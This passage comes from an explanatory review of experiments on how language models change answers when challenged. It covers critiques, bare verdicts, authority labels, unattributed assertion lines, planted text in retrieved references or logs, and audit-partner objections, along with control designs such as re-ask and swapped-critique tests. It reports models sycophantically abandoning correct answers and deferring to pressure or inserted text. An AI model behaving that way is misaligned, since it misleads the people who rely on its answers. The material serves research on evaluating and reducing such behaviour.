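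Kumaran and colleagues then started a second exchange containing the question and advice from a fictitious model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The advice agreed with Gemma's first answer, disagreed with it, or gave no answer. They either showed Gemma its first answer or replaced it with "xx". A language model's only record of its first answer is the text in its prompt, so hiding that text removes the model's commitment to the answer, while the researchers still know how confident it was.

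Opposing advice changed 85% of the answers when the model could not see its first answer and 39% when it could. Even without advice, seeing the answer raised Gemma's confidence in it. This effect disappeared when the researchers attributed the visible answer to another model, so Gemma seems to favour an answer because it is its own.

To judge whether these changes were reasonable, they compared Gemma with an ideal Bayesian observer. Let p be the model's confidence in its answer and q the adviser's accuracy. On a two-option question, after the adviser disagrees, the confidence should be

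p′ = p × (1 − q) / [p × (1 − q) + (1 − p) × q]

When Gemma's first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as this formula warrants, but supporting advice moved it only 1.1 times as far. When the answer was visible, the ratio for opposing advice was still 2.0 after correcting for the boost from seeing it.

Gemma also switched answers when its confidence was far too high to justify it. An ideal observer switches when the adviser's accuracy exceeds its own confidence. It ignores a 50% adviser, whose answer is no better than a coin toss, and switches for a 70% adviser only if its confidence is below 0.70. When its initial answer was hidden, Gemma switched more often than not if its initial confidence was below 0.77 with the 50% adviser or below 0.96 with the 70% adviser.

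Gemma's bias toward its own answer and its oversensitivity to criticism can partly cancel out. After opposing advice, its confidence was on average 0.30 below the ideal when its first answer was hidden, but 0.09 above it when the answer was visible. Critique-and-revise loops normally keep the first solution visible, so a moderate harm rate there could understate how strongly the model reacts to the criticism itself.

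The formula works because the advice was only a verdict with a stated accuracy. A critique that contains an argument has no equally simple benchmark, since the receiver should also respond to the argument's quality.

### Separating a weak preference from a strong push

The same loss of confidence can leave one solver's answer unchanged and flip another's. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, measured the two parts of this separately in 56 open models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. Each question had one true and one false answer, and the truth-preference margin is

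S = log P(true answer) − log P(false answer)

S₀ is the margin by which a model prefers the true answer to the false one under a neutral prompt, and Sₜ is the same margin when the prompt includes pressure towards the false answer. The push is S₀ − Sₜ, and the answer flips when the push is larger than S₀. A model can therefore flip because it only weakly preferred the true answer or because the pressure reduced that preference a lot.

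This distinction changes the explanation for why instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, makes many models more robust. In matched pairs of models, tuning lowered the flip rate from 23.3% to 16.3%. De Marez and colleagues found that tuned models had much larger initial margins, so they started further from flipping. They found no clear reduction in how far pressure moved the tuned models, relative to the spread of each model's own margins.

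Every push in this study was towards a false answer, on questions where the model preferred the true one. A large margin protects a right answer, but it would protect a wrong answer from a valid correction just as well.

De Marez and colleagues' results on stated certainty seem to conflict with those of Basta and colleagues. When a user endorsed the false answer, De Marez and colleagues found that the flip rate rose from 17% for a "very unsure" user to 47% for a "very sure" one. One likely reason for the conflict is the range of wording. De Marez and colleagues' statements ranged from open doubt to certainty, whereas even the mildest statements in Basta and colleagues' study rejected the model's answer and told it to change. Moving from doubt to assertion may matter more than making an assertion more forceful. The studies also used different models, and De Marez and colleagues put the pressure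 in the original prompt, before the model had answered.

### A fall from 0.90 to 0.55

Suppose a solver answers a two-option question correctly and assigns its answer a probability of 0.90. A critic calls the answer "definitely wrong", and the probability falls to 0.55. The solver keeps its answer, so this case doesn't count toward the harm rate.

In log odds, the margin falls from log(0.90/0.10) = 2.20 to log(0.55/0.45) = 0.20. The push is 2.00, just short of the 2.20 needed for a flip. The same push would have flipped a solver that started at 0.80, with a margin of 1.39. A second, equally hard push would flip this solver too, lowering its margin to −1.80 and the probability of the right answer to 0.14. Even after the first critique alone, a solver that samples its answers would be wrong 45% of the time instead of 10%.

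Whether the fall was excessive depends on the critic's accuracy. Suppose the solver has a confidence of 0.90 in each of 100 solutions, and 90 of them are right. A critic whose verdicts are right 60% of the time, on right and wrong solutions alike, objects to 36 of the 90 right solutions and 6 of the 10 wrong ones. Since 36 of the 42 solutions it objects to are right, an objection should lower the solver's confidence to 36/42, or 0.86. The actual fall of 0.35 is about eight times the warranted fall of 0.04.

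The critic approves the other 58 solutions, of which 54 are right, so approval should raise confidence to 0.93. Averaged over all 100 solutions, confidence should stay at 0.90. If a well-calibrated solver becomes less confident on average after reading a critic's comments on a representative set, it is giving the objections too much weight. This check doesn't require scoring the arguments, but the solver must be well calibrated, because an overconfident one could lose confidence on average for good reason.

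This works only if the probabilities are calibrated. Kumaran and colleagues divided Gemma's raw scores by 3.3 before turning them into probabilities. For a solver that needs the same correction, a raw probability of 0.9993 becomes 0.90, and 0.66 becomes 0.55. Someone reading only the raw figures would think the solver had started out almost certain.

Many commercial models don't expose these scores, and a proof or program has no single answer letter to read. Repeated sampling is an alternative. With 100 fresh answers before the critique and 100 after, a fall from 90% to 55% would have a standard error of about 6 points, which is small enough to detect the fall, but this takes 200 runs per solution.

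### When a confident tone is evidence

The main objection to treating stated confidence as pressure is that honest confidence is informative. A critic that has found an input on which a program fails should express more confidence than one that only objects to the program's structure. If a researcher penalised every effect of confident wording, the critic would learn to describe a proven bug and a vague suspicion with the same confidence, and the solver could no longer use that confidence to tell them apart.

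A critic's stated confidence should track its accuracy. If a critic says it is 90% sure, it should be right in about 90% of those cases. Qu and colleagues similarly recommend that groups of models give a member extra weight only for its past calibration or its reliability on the task, not for its title. Receivers can use information about accuracy. Gemma changed its answer more often when Kumaran and colleagues described the adviser as more accurate, although it changed far too often overall.

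In the experiments on wording, the challenger's stated confidence was unrelated to whether it was right, but the receiver had no way to know that. A model that gives extra weight to a confident speaker may be following a rule that works elsewhere. Like the experiments with an assigned direction, these show how a critic could influence a receiver by sounding sure, but only a critic's own record can show whether it sounds surer than it should.

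However, a critic can be perfectly calibrated without telling the solver anything about a particular program. On CodeContests, where about 92% of the first programs were wrong, a critic could do this by claiming to be 92% sure that each one was wrong. A better measure is how much more often the critic makes its most confident objections to wrong solutions than to right ones. In the worked example, the fall from 0.90 to 0.55 would be fully justified if "definitely wrong" were about 7.4 times as common on wrong solutions as on right ones. If it were equally common on both, the solver should have stayed at 0.90.

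## Hiding the speaker from the receiver

A solver that reads "definitely wrong" usually also learns who wrote it, and it may give way to the writer rather than to the words. A blind-receiver control (a descriptive name, not an established term) tests for this. It keeps the part of the critique that bears on the answer, removes every sign of who is speaking, and counts how many right answers the solver still loses. With a re-ask control as well, two subtractions divide up the harm:

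effect of the speaker = harm rate with the speaker named − harm rate with the speaker hidden

effect of the remaining text = harm rate with the speaker hidden − harm rate when re-asked

The second difference can't come from deference to a named person or group, but it may still come from pressure, such as repetition or a verdict given without reasons.

### The same wrong answer with nobody behind it

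Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, ran this control on six open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They used seven sets of multiple-choice questions covering school science, professional knowledge, common misconceptions and short reasoning puzzles.

Hu and Qu had each model pick an option, then showed the model its answer, inserted six lines that all asserted one option, and asked again. To attack a right answer, they asserted whichever wrong option the model had rated most likely. In the no-source condition, every line read "The answer is X", under a heading that mentioned no speaker. In the other conditions, the lines attributed the same option to numbered people, to named peers who hedged slightly, or to a panel of expert professors.

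A request to double-check broke 10.3% of right answers, and six neutral reminders that named no option broke 19.7%.

| Who asserts the option | Harm rate, wrong option asserted | Repair rate, right option asserted | Harm rate, right option asserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 66.5% | 63.1% | 25.7% |
| Numbered people | 57.4% | 55.5% | 24.8% |
| Named peers | 66.8% | 63.4% | 16.2% |
| Expert panel | 79.4% | 78.4% | 15.7% |

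With the re-ask rate subtracted, 81% of the expert panel's effect remains when the lines have no speaker. Attributing the lines to numbered people did less harm than attributing them to no one. In every row, the harm rate for wrong assertions is within four points of the repair rate for right ones. The lines therefore seem to have acted almost entirely as pressure, with or without a speaker.

The last column shows that when unattributed lines supported a right answer, the solvers still abandoned it 25.7% of the time, more often than after the neutral reminders. Some of the 66.5% therefore probably comes from inserting any text at all, perhaps because the solvers took it as a hint to change something. They abandoned right answers less often when the expert panel supported them. The gap between the harm from wrong lines and the harm from right ones is 40.8 points with no speaker and 63.7 with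 the panel. By this measure, 64% of the effect survives without a speaker, which is still most of it but less than the 81% above, and the speaker's share is about twice as large.

The averages also hide large differences between models. Attributing the lines to numbered people lowered the harm rate of Qwen2.5-7B from 91.8% to 60.9% but raised that of Llama-3.1-8B from 68.6% to 77.8%. The expert panel did more harm than no speaker in all six models, by 1.6 to 29.7 points.

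### Option letters, wording and hidden speakers

A solver might copy an option letter from the inserted text. Hu and Qu tested this by asserting an option that didn't exist, such as E on a four-option question. The harm rate fell to 15.2%, below the rate for neutral reminders, so a letter alone isn't enough to cause the harm. Six differently worded lines still turned 65.9% of right answers wrong, so the lines didn't have to be identical.

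Hiding the answer options gave a less clear result. With open answers, two of the models lost about 49% of their right answers when simply asked again, and 75.4% in the no-source condition. The inserted lines therefore added 26.5 points, compared with 56 in the main test. The expert-panel condition added only another 2.1 points.

Unattributed lines could still suggest an unnamed speaker. Hu and Qu therefore put the wrong answer in other kinds of text, and found harm rates of 80.4% for a retrieved reference, 74.8% for an unknown webpage and 67.7% for a corrupted log. In another test, on two models, they kept six identical lines and changed only a short phrase about where the text came from. The harm rate was 98.7% when the phrase named an expert, 91.5% when it named a person, 97.0% when it gave no source and 52.0% when it described the text as an unrelated random string.

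Whether the text looked like evidence therefore seems to have mattered more than whether a person was speaking. Even the random string did considerable harm, since simply asking the same two models again turned only 7.5% of right answers wrong on the same question sets. None of these checks rules out that a solver attributes the lines to the user who sent the prompt or treats them as an answer key.

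### Why one bare line can outdo six speakers

Hu and Qu also varied the number of lines that asserted the wrong answer. They either repeated one unattributed line or gave each line to a different named speaker. These are the harm rates for the same two models.

| Wrong-answer lines | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unattributed line, repeated | 91.6% | 83.0% | 81.4% | 74.7% |
| A different named speaker for each line | 51.3% | 67.2% | 68.6% | 62.7% |

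A reader who weighs evidence should give much more weight to agreement among independent speakers than to repetition by one speaker. Suppose each speaker is right 60% of the time on a two-option question. An answer from one speaker then has odds of 1.5 to 1 of being right, even if that speaker repeats it six times. If six independent speakers give the same answer, the odds are 1.5⁶, or about 11 to 1.

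The models did almost the reverse. A single copy of the unattributed line did the most harm and further copies reduced it, so repetition doesn't explain why the line was so effective. Hu and Qu suggest that one line works as a concise cue, while many identical lines begin to look like tampering. The named speakers start 40 points lower, probably because "The answer is X" looks like a fact until a named person says it, when it becomes an opinion that could be mistaken. Adding more named speakers makes up some of the difference, but never all of it.

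Exact harm rates in these tests depend heavily on the prompt. Six unattributed lines broke 97.0% of right answers in the test of source phrases and 74.7% here, although both tests used the same two models and question sets. That 22.3-point difference is larger than the 12.9 points the expert panel added in the main experiment.

### Labels with larger effects

Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, found that the label can matter a great deal. They asked eight models open-ended trivia questions and added a note endorsing a wrong answer. When the note credited a "verified source", seven of the eight abandoned between 45% and 88% of their right answers. Most of these models abandoned fewer when a user claiming expertise endorsed the same answer. However, the user was only "pretty sure", while the source stated the answer without hedging, so the hedge may explain some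 of the difference.

In the five open models, a hedged suggestion always did the least harm and a verified source the most. Kumar and Chopra didn't report a condition that gave the answer without a source, so their results can't show how much of the harm would remain without a label. In the smaller models that Hu and Qu tested, the answer alone already turned two thirds of right answers wrong, which left less room for a label to add to the harm.

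Kumar and Chopra also suppressed the label's effect without changing the prompt. They compared a model's internal activations with and without a source's endorsement, then removed the component that the endorsement added. In Qwen3.5-27B, this lowered agreement with a wrong source by 70 points but agreement with a wrong user by only 17. Removing the component for a user's endorsement lowered agreement with a wrong source by 11 points and with a wrong user by 42. The model therefore seems to process the two labels partly separately, so a test that hides only the user could miss deference to a document.

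*When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) studies another kind of label in groups of models that answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again. The usual prompt identifies one answer as the model's own and the other as a peer's. The anonymous version presents both as numbered opinions in random order.

On professional medicine questions, Qwen2.5-32B adopted a disagreeing peer's answer 80% of the time with speaker labels and 51% without. Both answers come from copies of the same model, and a receiver that tossed a coin would also choose the peer's answer about half the time, so the 51% isn't evidence of better judgment. The harm and repair rates are more useful. Removing the labels cut the harm rate, at which right models gave way to wrong peers, by 64.3%, but cut the repair rate, at which wrong models accepted corrections from right peers, by only 14.9%. The ratio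 of repair to harm therefore rose by a factor of about 2.4, which suggests that the labels had mostly added pressure to switch answers.

### Arguments without a speaker

A critique normally includes an argument, and in *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) tested arguments without attributing them to a speaker. They instructed a model to defend a wrong option in 1, 3, 5 or 10 sentences, without hedging, and to explain why every other option was wrong. In a fresh session, the same model answered the question normally. If it was right, it then read the argument, which was introduced only as reasoning that supported another choice. They drew the questions from all 57 subjects in MMLU and turned off the models' extended reasoning.

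The harm rates below are averages over the four lengths. For the last column, a note told the model that it had produced the reasoning itself in an earlier session.

| Model | Anonymous argument | Argument labelled as the model's own |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.3% | 97.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.8% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.3% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.3% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 30.4% |
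| Gemma-4-26B | 23.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.5% | 20.3% |

The label raised the harm rate by 7.1 points on average. It was also misleading. It presented the reasoning as the model's own response to the same question, but the researchers had instructed the model to defend that option. The model might have discounted the argument if the label had disclosed the instruction.

Argument length made little difference on average. One-sentence arguments overturned 48.4% of right answers, and ten-sentence arguments overturned 50.2%. The two smaller Qwen models changed right answers to wrong ones about 10 percentage points more often with the longest arguments, while GPT-5.1, Gemma and the largest Qwen model did so slightly less often, though these decreases could be due to chance.

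It is hard to tell how much of the harm came from the arguments themselves. The instructions required every argument to begin by declaring its option correct, and Hu and Qu found that a bare declaration can be enough to cause harm. In the challenge, the receiver then had to say what the correct answer was "given this new reasoning", which implies that something should change. Testing a version with only the opening declaration would show what the rest of the argument contributes.

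Harm rates ranged from 20.9% in elementary mathematics to 80.8% in moral disputes. This variation suggests that the solvers did more than copy the declared option. Models can check arithmetic themselves, but it is easier to make a plausible case for another option when the question is about a moral dispute.

Nikeghbal and colleagues also had the models read each other's ten-sentence arguments. Which model was challenged explained 76.7% of the variation in harm rates, and which model wrote the argument explained 12.0%. Arguments from GPT-5.1 and two other robust models turned at least 57% of the other models' right answers wrong, while those from Llama-3.1-8B turned only 24%. But each average excludes the writing model's own answers, so Llama's omits the most easily swayed model in the study, Llama itself. Even if all seven models had written equally persuasive arguments, the published averages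 imply that Llama would have scored about 40% and GPT-5.1 about 54%.

The researchers then built a benchmark called MaxFlip from the argument that had misled the most models on each question. These arguments raised the average harm rate from 50.2% to 61.5%. But the researchers measured this on the same seven models they had used to choose the arguments, so the increase on new models could be smaller.

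The study challenged only correct answers, so it measures the harm that challenges do but not how well they correct wrong answers. It also had no control in which models were asked again without a challenge. This matters most for models such as Qwen3.5-35B, where ordinary changes of answer could account for a larger part of the 17.5%.

### A named speaker with no argument

*Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (Wang, 2026) used the opposite design, naming the speaker and leaving out the argument. A model played a senior associate on an audit team and estimated what a fictional manufacturer should set aside for unpaid bills, obsolete stock or warranty claims. A challenger then called the estimate "too high" or "too low", said there was no new information, and asked the model to reconsider. The challenger was the partner in charge of the audit, a colleague, a reviewer from another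 firm, or the client's chief financial officer (CFO).

Wang measured movement on a scale where 0 is the client's recorded figure and 100 is the audit team's expectation. In one case the client had recorded $850,000 and the team expected about $1.95 million, so 10 points equaled $110,000. The table gives the average movement after "too high" and then after "too low".

| Model | Partner | Colleague | Outside reviewer | Client's CFO |
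|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | −7 / +16 | 0 / +7 | 0 / +6 | 0 / 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4 / +10 | −4 / +5 | −1 / +3 | 0 / 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −20 / +30 | −1 / 0 | −2 / +3 | 0 / 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning | −59 / +77 | −18 / +50 | −57 / +59 | +3 / +71 |

Sonnet changed its estimate a lot when the partner objected, but hardly at all when anyone else sent the same message. A vague objection contains no figure for the model to adopt, so the speaker's identity is almost the only thing it can weigh. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, revised its estimate in only 8% of cases when the partner called it too low, and never in response to the other challenges.

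The GPT-6 models and Opus changed their estimates mainly when someone called them too low, while Sonnet and Gemma moved in both directions when the partner objected. Averaging the signed changes would have hidden much of this, because Gemma's −59 and +77 average to only +9. Gemma also raised its estimate when the CFO called it too low but did not lower it when the CFO called it too high. This may be reasonable, since a client has little reason to argue for a larger reserve unless it is needed.

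The neutral control thanked the model and asked it to confirm or revise its estimate. Ten of the twelve model configurations barely changed their estimates, so the request alone explains little of their response to a challenge. The two Qwen configurations changed theirs by 14 to 15 points without any challenge.

Wang then added a career inducement to some of the partner's and CFO's messages. The partner mentioned that the model was the front runner for promotion, and the CFO hinted at a job with the client. Messages with an inducement moved the estimates 11.8 points less than plain challenges did. But a filler sentence of matching length, such as one about a rescheduled meeting, also reduced movement. Compared with the filler, the inducement reduced movement by only 5.8 points, so about half of the apparent effect came from adding a sentence of any kind.

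The filler has to be neutral as well as the right length. Wang's first filler for the partner said the working papers were in good order, which implied approval and reduced movement by itself. Both inducements also praised the model, so praise may account for some of the remaining 5.8 points. It is more certain that the models recognised the inducement, because they named a threat to independence or a similar concern 59 percentage points more often with it than with the filler.

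The models' explanations for revised estimates usually cited the case materials, and only a minority mentioned the challenger. Hu and Qu found something similar when they asked models to justify answers changed after unattributed lines. Of these justifications, 95% gave reasons from the question's content, and only 1.4% mentioned reconsidering. The solver's explanation is therefore a poor substitute for a control that changes who is speaking.

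The cases have no correct estimate, so the study measures how much auditors change their estimates, not whether the changes make them better or worse. An auditor who raises an estimate from 40 to 100 after a "too low" challenge might be correcting an error or abandoning a sound judgment.

### When the speaker's name is evidence

Hiding the speaker can also remove information that the solver should use. Suppose a solver is right 70% of the time on two-option questions. Critic A, whose verdicts are right 90% of the time, reviews half of its answers, and critic B, whose verdicts are right 50% of the time, reviews the rest. The solver knows how accurate each critic is.

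If the solver can see who is speaking, it should follow A and ignore B. Its accuracy is then 90% on A's half and 70% on B's, or 80% overall, with a harm rate of 5%. If the names are hidden, the average verdict is right 70% of the time, no better than the solver's own answers. Accuracy is then 70% whether the solver follows every verdict or ignores them all, and following them all gives a harm rate of 30%. A higher harm rate with names hidden could therefore mean that the names had helped the solver ignore a bad critic.

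Choi and colleagues looked for this drawback by giving one model in a debate the role of a doctor and another the role of a general assistant. Anonymity reduced agreement with both by a third. But both roles were right about 80% of the time when answering alone, so hiding the doctor's title removed no information about accuracy. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the question needs a test with larger differences in expertise.

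Such a test could replace names and titles with each critic's measured accuracy on similar problems. This could remove the influence of prestige while leaving the solver the information needed to weigh a verdict.

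## Removing the verdict or swapping the critique

An anonymous critique still gives the solver at least three things: a second chance to answer, a verdict on the first answer, and specific comments. Any of them can change an answer, so each needs its own control. Asking the question again without a critique measures the effect of a second chance. Deleting the word "incorrect" but keeping the comments, or sending only that word, tests the verdict. Replacing the comments with generic advice or with a critique of some other solution tests the comments.

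### Taking out the word "incorrect"

*Epistemic Regret Minimization* tests the effect of the verdict using CausalT5K, a set of short scenarios that each contain a causal claim. The solver answers yes or no to whether the claim is valid. In the main experiment, run in early 2026, "Are you sure?" corrected 31% of GPT-4 Turbo's wrong answers and a full critique corrected 91%. But unlike "Are you sure?", the prompt with the critique told the solver that its judgment was incorrect, attributed the comments to a "senior auditor", and included an explanation written in advance for the benchmark.

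In an April follow-up, the researchers sent six messages to solvers with right answers as well as wrong ones. GPT-4o wrote some of the comments after reading only the scenario and the solver's reasoning. The paper calls these label-free because GPT-4o didn't have the correct answer. The causal comments raised problems such as a hidden common cause, while the non-causal comments were similarly detailed but avoided causal vocabulary.

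| Message | GPT-4 Turbo: harm / repair | GPT-5.2: harm / repair |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 6.1% / 53.5% | 0% / 93.8% |
| "Incorrect", no comments | 30.6% / 81.8% | 30.0% / 84.5% |
| "Incorrect" and the benchmark's explanation | 6.1% / 89.4% | 14.3% / 92.6% |
| Causal comments, no verdict | 0% / 55.9% | 0% / 93.1% |
| Non-causal comments, no verdict | 0% / 34.5% | 0% / 92.1% |
| "Incorrect" and causal comments | 10.2% / 84.7% | 27.1% / 91.4% |

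For GPT-4 Turbo, most of the full critique's advantage over "Are you sure?" came from the verdict. The bare word "incorrect" raised the repair rate by 28 points, and the benchmark's explanation added only another 8. The bare verdict also raised the harm rate by about 25 points. Uninformed pressure on yes/no questions produces nearly equal increases like these.

When the verdict "incorrect" came with causal comments, GPT-4 Turbo broke 5 of 49 right answers, compared with 15 without them. Its repair rate also rose slightly. The same comments barely helped GPT-5.2, which lost 27% of its right answers with them and 30% without.

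The causal comments helped less than the paper's emphasis on them suggests. They repaired 21 percentage points more of GPT-4 Turbo's wrong answers than the non-causal comments did, and the paper concludes that causal content is essential for this model. But they repaired 95 of 170 wrong answers, while "Are you sure?" repaired 91. In another run on the same 170 answers, the gap was wider, at 64% to 53%. The non-causal comments did much worse than "Are you sure?", perhaps because a long review that finds no serious fault makes the solver more likely to keep its answer. A critic can therefore outperform a weak substitute while adding little to what a second attempt would achieve without it.

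The results for GPT-5.2 need more caution. In February it answered 50 of the 1,360 scenarios wrongly, but in the April run the scorer marked about 1,350 wrong. That would leave about ten correct answers, and the paper doesn't explain how each harm test used roughly 49. "Are you sure?" also fixed 94% of the wrong answers in April, compared with 24.5% in February. The researchers suspect that the model behind the name changed. When that question alone fixes almost every wrong answer, a verdict has little room to raise the repair rate. The fall in repairs from 93.1% to 91.4% is small enough to be chance, and we can learn little from it about how "incorrect" affects GPT-5.2 when it has made a real mistake.

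### How much to trust a harm rate of zero

Each zero in the table for comments without a verdict comes from about 49 right answers, so the 95% confidence interval for the harm rate runs from 0% to about 7%. The interval for the 10.2% measured with the verdict runs from about 3% to 22%, so the two overlap. Pooling the conditions makes the effect of the verdict much clearer. GPT-4 Turbo lost 23 of 147 right answers across the three messages that said "incorrect", compared with 3 of 147 across the other three. GPT-5.2 lost 35 of 147 across the messages that said "incorrect" and 0 of 146 across the others.

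The paper reports about 300 tests in which comments without a verdict broke no right answers, but the runs add up to only 245. Two kinds of comment, tested with two models on 49 answers, make 196, and a repeat run with GPT-4 Turbo adds 49. Those tests probably also reuse many of the same answers. Elsewhere in the paper, non-causal comments without a verdict broke about one right answer in 50 in a separate comparison, and causal comments without one broke up to 4.2% in a test on five models.

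These small differences matter because GPT-4 Turbo started with far more right answers (1,190) than wrong ones (170). If every answer received the same message, the measured rates would give these results.

| Message to every answer | Repaired | Broken | Accuracy (87.5% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 91 | 73 | 88.8% |
| "Incorrect", no comments | 139 | 364 | 71.0% |
| "Incorrect" and causal comments | 144 | 121 | 89.2% |
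| Causal comments, no verdict | 95 | 0 | 94.5% |

Adding "incorrect" to the causal comments repairs 49 more wrong answers but breaks 121 more right ones. However, if the true harm rate without the verdict were 7%, the comments alone would break about 83 right answers and repair 95 wrong ones, so almost all of their benefit would disappear. Ruling out a harm rate that high would require testing several hundred initially right answers per condition.

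The verdict added 28.8 points to the repair rate and 10.2 to the harm rate, so it raises accuracy only when the solver is right less than about 74% of the time. A critic could apply the same threshold to single answers and say "incorrect" only when it estimates that the answer has less than a 74% chance of being right. For GPT-5.2, the verdict increased harm without increasing repairs, so there is no such trade-off in these data.

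The zeros might also depend on whether the comments favored "yes" or "no". CausalT5K's scenarios are built so that the tempting answer, based on a correlation, is wrong. In the paper's worked examples, the tempting answer is "yes, the claim is valid" and the right answer is "no". A critic that looks for hidden common causes will usually find reasons to doubt a causal claim. If most right answers were "no", its comments would usually favor the right answer, giving high repair and no harm even if the critic couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones. Reporting the harm rate separately for right answers of "yes" and "no" would check this.

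### Substituting another message

Deleting a verdict leaves the comments in place. To find out whether the comments matter, an experimenter can instead send the solver comments on something else. Zhang and Emu (2027), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, developed this method for models that exchange internal numerical states instead of text. One model works on a problem and passes its states to a second model, which gives the final answer. The researchers compared four conditions:

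- the real message, produced from the problem at hand
- a message of similar length that the same sender produced from a different problem in the test set
- a message that the receiver produced itself, with the same amount of computation
- no message

Two of their five measures use accuracy. The content-attributable gain is accuracy with the real message minus accuracy with the message about another problem. The self-substitution gap is accuracy with the real message minus accuracy with the receiver's own, and it measures what a separate sender adds. The total effect then splits exactly into two parts:

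real − none = (other problem − none) + (real − other problem)

The first part is the effect of receiving any message of this kind, and the second is the effect of the message being about the right problem. The table shows both in percentage points for two sizes of Qwen3.

| Solver and benchmark | Total effect | Message about another problem | Content-attributable gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, GSM8K | −1.0 | −6.2 | +5.2 |
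| 8B, GSM8K | +1.7 | +4.0 | −2.3 |
| 4B, MATH-500 | +15.0 | +8.3 | +6.7 |
| 8B, MATH-500 | +10.0 | +8.1 | +1.9 |

On GSM8K, irrelevant messages lowered the smaller model's score, but relevant content made up for most of the loss, so the score hardly changed overall. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the larger model gained 10 points, 8 of which it gained even when the message was about a different problem. The larger model did no better with its own messages than with no message. Each test used only 40 to 100 problems, and the 1.9-point gain from content could easily be zero.

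The other three measures don't depend on whether the final answer is right. One tests whether the message reveals if the sender's answer was correct. The other two measure how far the receiver's output probabilities shift when a message is added and when it is swapped. Zhang and Emu found that large shifts didn't reliably come with better scores. For a critic, the first measure would test discrimination, meaning whether someone who reads only the critique can tell if the solution was right. The other two would measure how strongly the solver reacts, which is a separate matter.

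The design carries over to written critiques with two changes. Zhang and Emu's receiver has no earlier answer to keep or abandon, but a critic's receiver does, so the "no message" condition becomes a re-ask control. Zhang and Emu also report accuracy over all problems, whereas an experimenter testing a critic has to calculate both parts separately for right and wrong solutions. On right solutions, the first part is the harm that any critique of this style would do, and the second is the harm or protection from these particular comments. Suppose 5% of right solutions become wrong after re-asking, 20% after a critique of another solution, and 22% after the real critique. Then 15 points of harm come from receiving a critique and 2 from its specific comments on this solution.

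However, a swapped written critique is harder to disguise than a swapped number. A solver that has just answered a question about yogurt will notice comments about train timetables and may ignore them, which would make the critic's pressure look smaller than it is. Critiques of a different solution to the same problem would be more believable, but some of their comments might apply by accident, or they might contain the right answer. It would be sensible to try both kinds and count how often the solver remarks on the mismatch.

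The swapped critique also has to match the original in verdict, length and stated confidence. Replacing a critique that has an "incorrect" verdict with an approving one changes the verdict as well as the argument. Zhang and Emu averaged the results of four replacement messages per problem. Averaging is useful for critiques too, since a single replacement might be unusually forceful. They also checked that replacing a message with itself changed nothing.

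### A second attempt without a critique

In *No More Stale Feedback*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used a re-ask control to test a critic they trained alongside its solver. The solver was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model working as an agent in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory. After a first attempt, the solver made either eight new attempts with critiques or eight without. The figures are average gains in reward over the first attempt.

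| Environment | Stage of training | New attempts, no critique | New attempts, with critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Early | +0.81 | +6.54 |
| WebShop | Middle | +0.59 | +5.42 |
| WebShop | Late | +0.23 | +7.54 |
| SciWorld | Early | +0.32 | +2.82 |
| SciWorld | Middle | +0.43 | +3.65 |
| SciWorld | Late | +0.34 | +3.78 |

Gains without a critique should be close to zero, since plain retries help about as often as they hurt. The control therefore confirms that the critiques had an effect beyond that of extra attempts, but average gains don't show how many correct attempts became incorrect.

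The critic also had no chance to talk the solver out of a correct solution, because it saw each attempt's official score and was instructed to write only "none" if the score was perfect. A critic without the score would have to decide for itself when to object, so the experiment provides little evidence about such a critic's harm rate.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from comments on the particular attempt. The critic's prompt included the scoring rules and asked for one or two high-level suggestions that didn't mention details of the attempt. Advice to check every requirement before buying a product could help with almost any shopping task. Li and colleagues had another model classify the WebShop critiques, and it labeled 62% of those from early in training as giving only coarse guidance, compared with 9% of those from late in training. If the critic did become more specific,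 critiques swapped between tasks should work fairly well early in training and worse later.

### Generic feedback

Generic feedback keeps the verdict and removes the specific comments. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tested it in CriticOPD, a method in which a small student model learns mathematics from a larger teacher. When the student's solution is wrong or unfinished, the teacher lists the errors, and the student rewrites the solution from the last one. The teacher then scores each word of the rewrite with the feedback in its context, and the student trains on those scores. The generic version tells the student only that its solution contains errors and asks it to check its reasoning and try again.

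The results below are the student's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks after training, when it works without any feedback.

| Feedback during training | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| Specific comments and the right answer | 54.6% |
| Specific comments only | 53.7% |
| Generic message | 53.1% |
| Right answer only | 48.7% |
| Ordinary training, no feedback or rewriting | 50.2% |

The generic message produced two thirds of the full method's gain over ordinary training. These figures come from one training run per version, and the researchers warn that differences below about half a point could be chance. Over three runs, accuracy was 50.1% with ordinary training, 52.9% with the generic message and 54.7% with the full method, so the generic message produced about 60% of the gain.

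This generic message is more informative than it looks. The teacher still finds the errors and chooses where the student restarts, so the student learns roughly where it went wrong without a specific comment. The message is also always true, because CriticOPD sends only wrong or unfinished solutions for critique. A cleaner control would choose the restart point at random and include correct solutions.

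Leaving out right solutions also hides the harm that false objections can do. In a separate check where the teacher had no reference answer, another model rated between 73% and 81% of the teacher's listed errors as real. The rest were objections to correct steps. Such an objection may waste some effort if the solution is already wrong, but it could make the solver abandon a right answer.

### When a critique gives away the answer

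Answer leakage occurs when a critique contains the correct answer, or enough of it to make the rest obvious. The solver can then copy the answer without identifying the error in its own solution. A critic with access to an answer key could write a line like "the answer is 75" under every solution and achieve a repair rate near 100%. This wouldn't harm any correct solutions, so including them in the test wouldn't expose the leakage.

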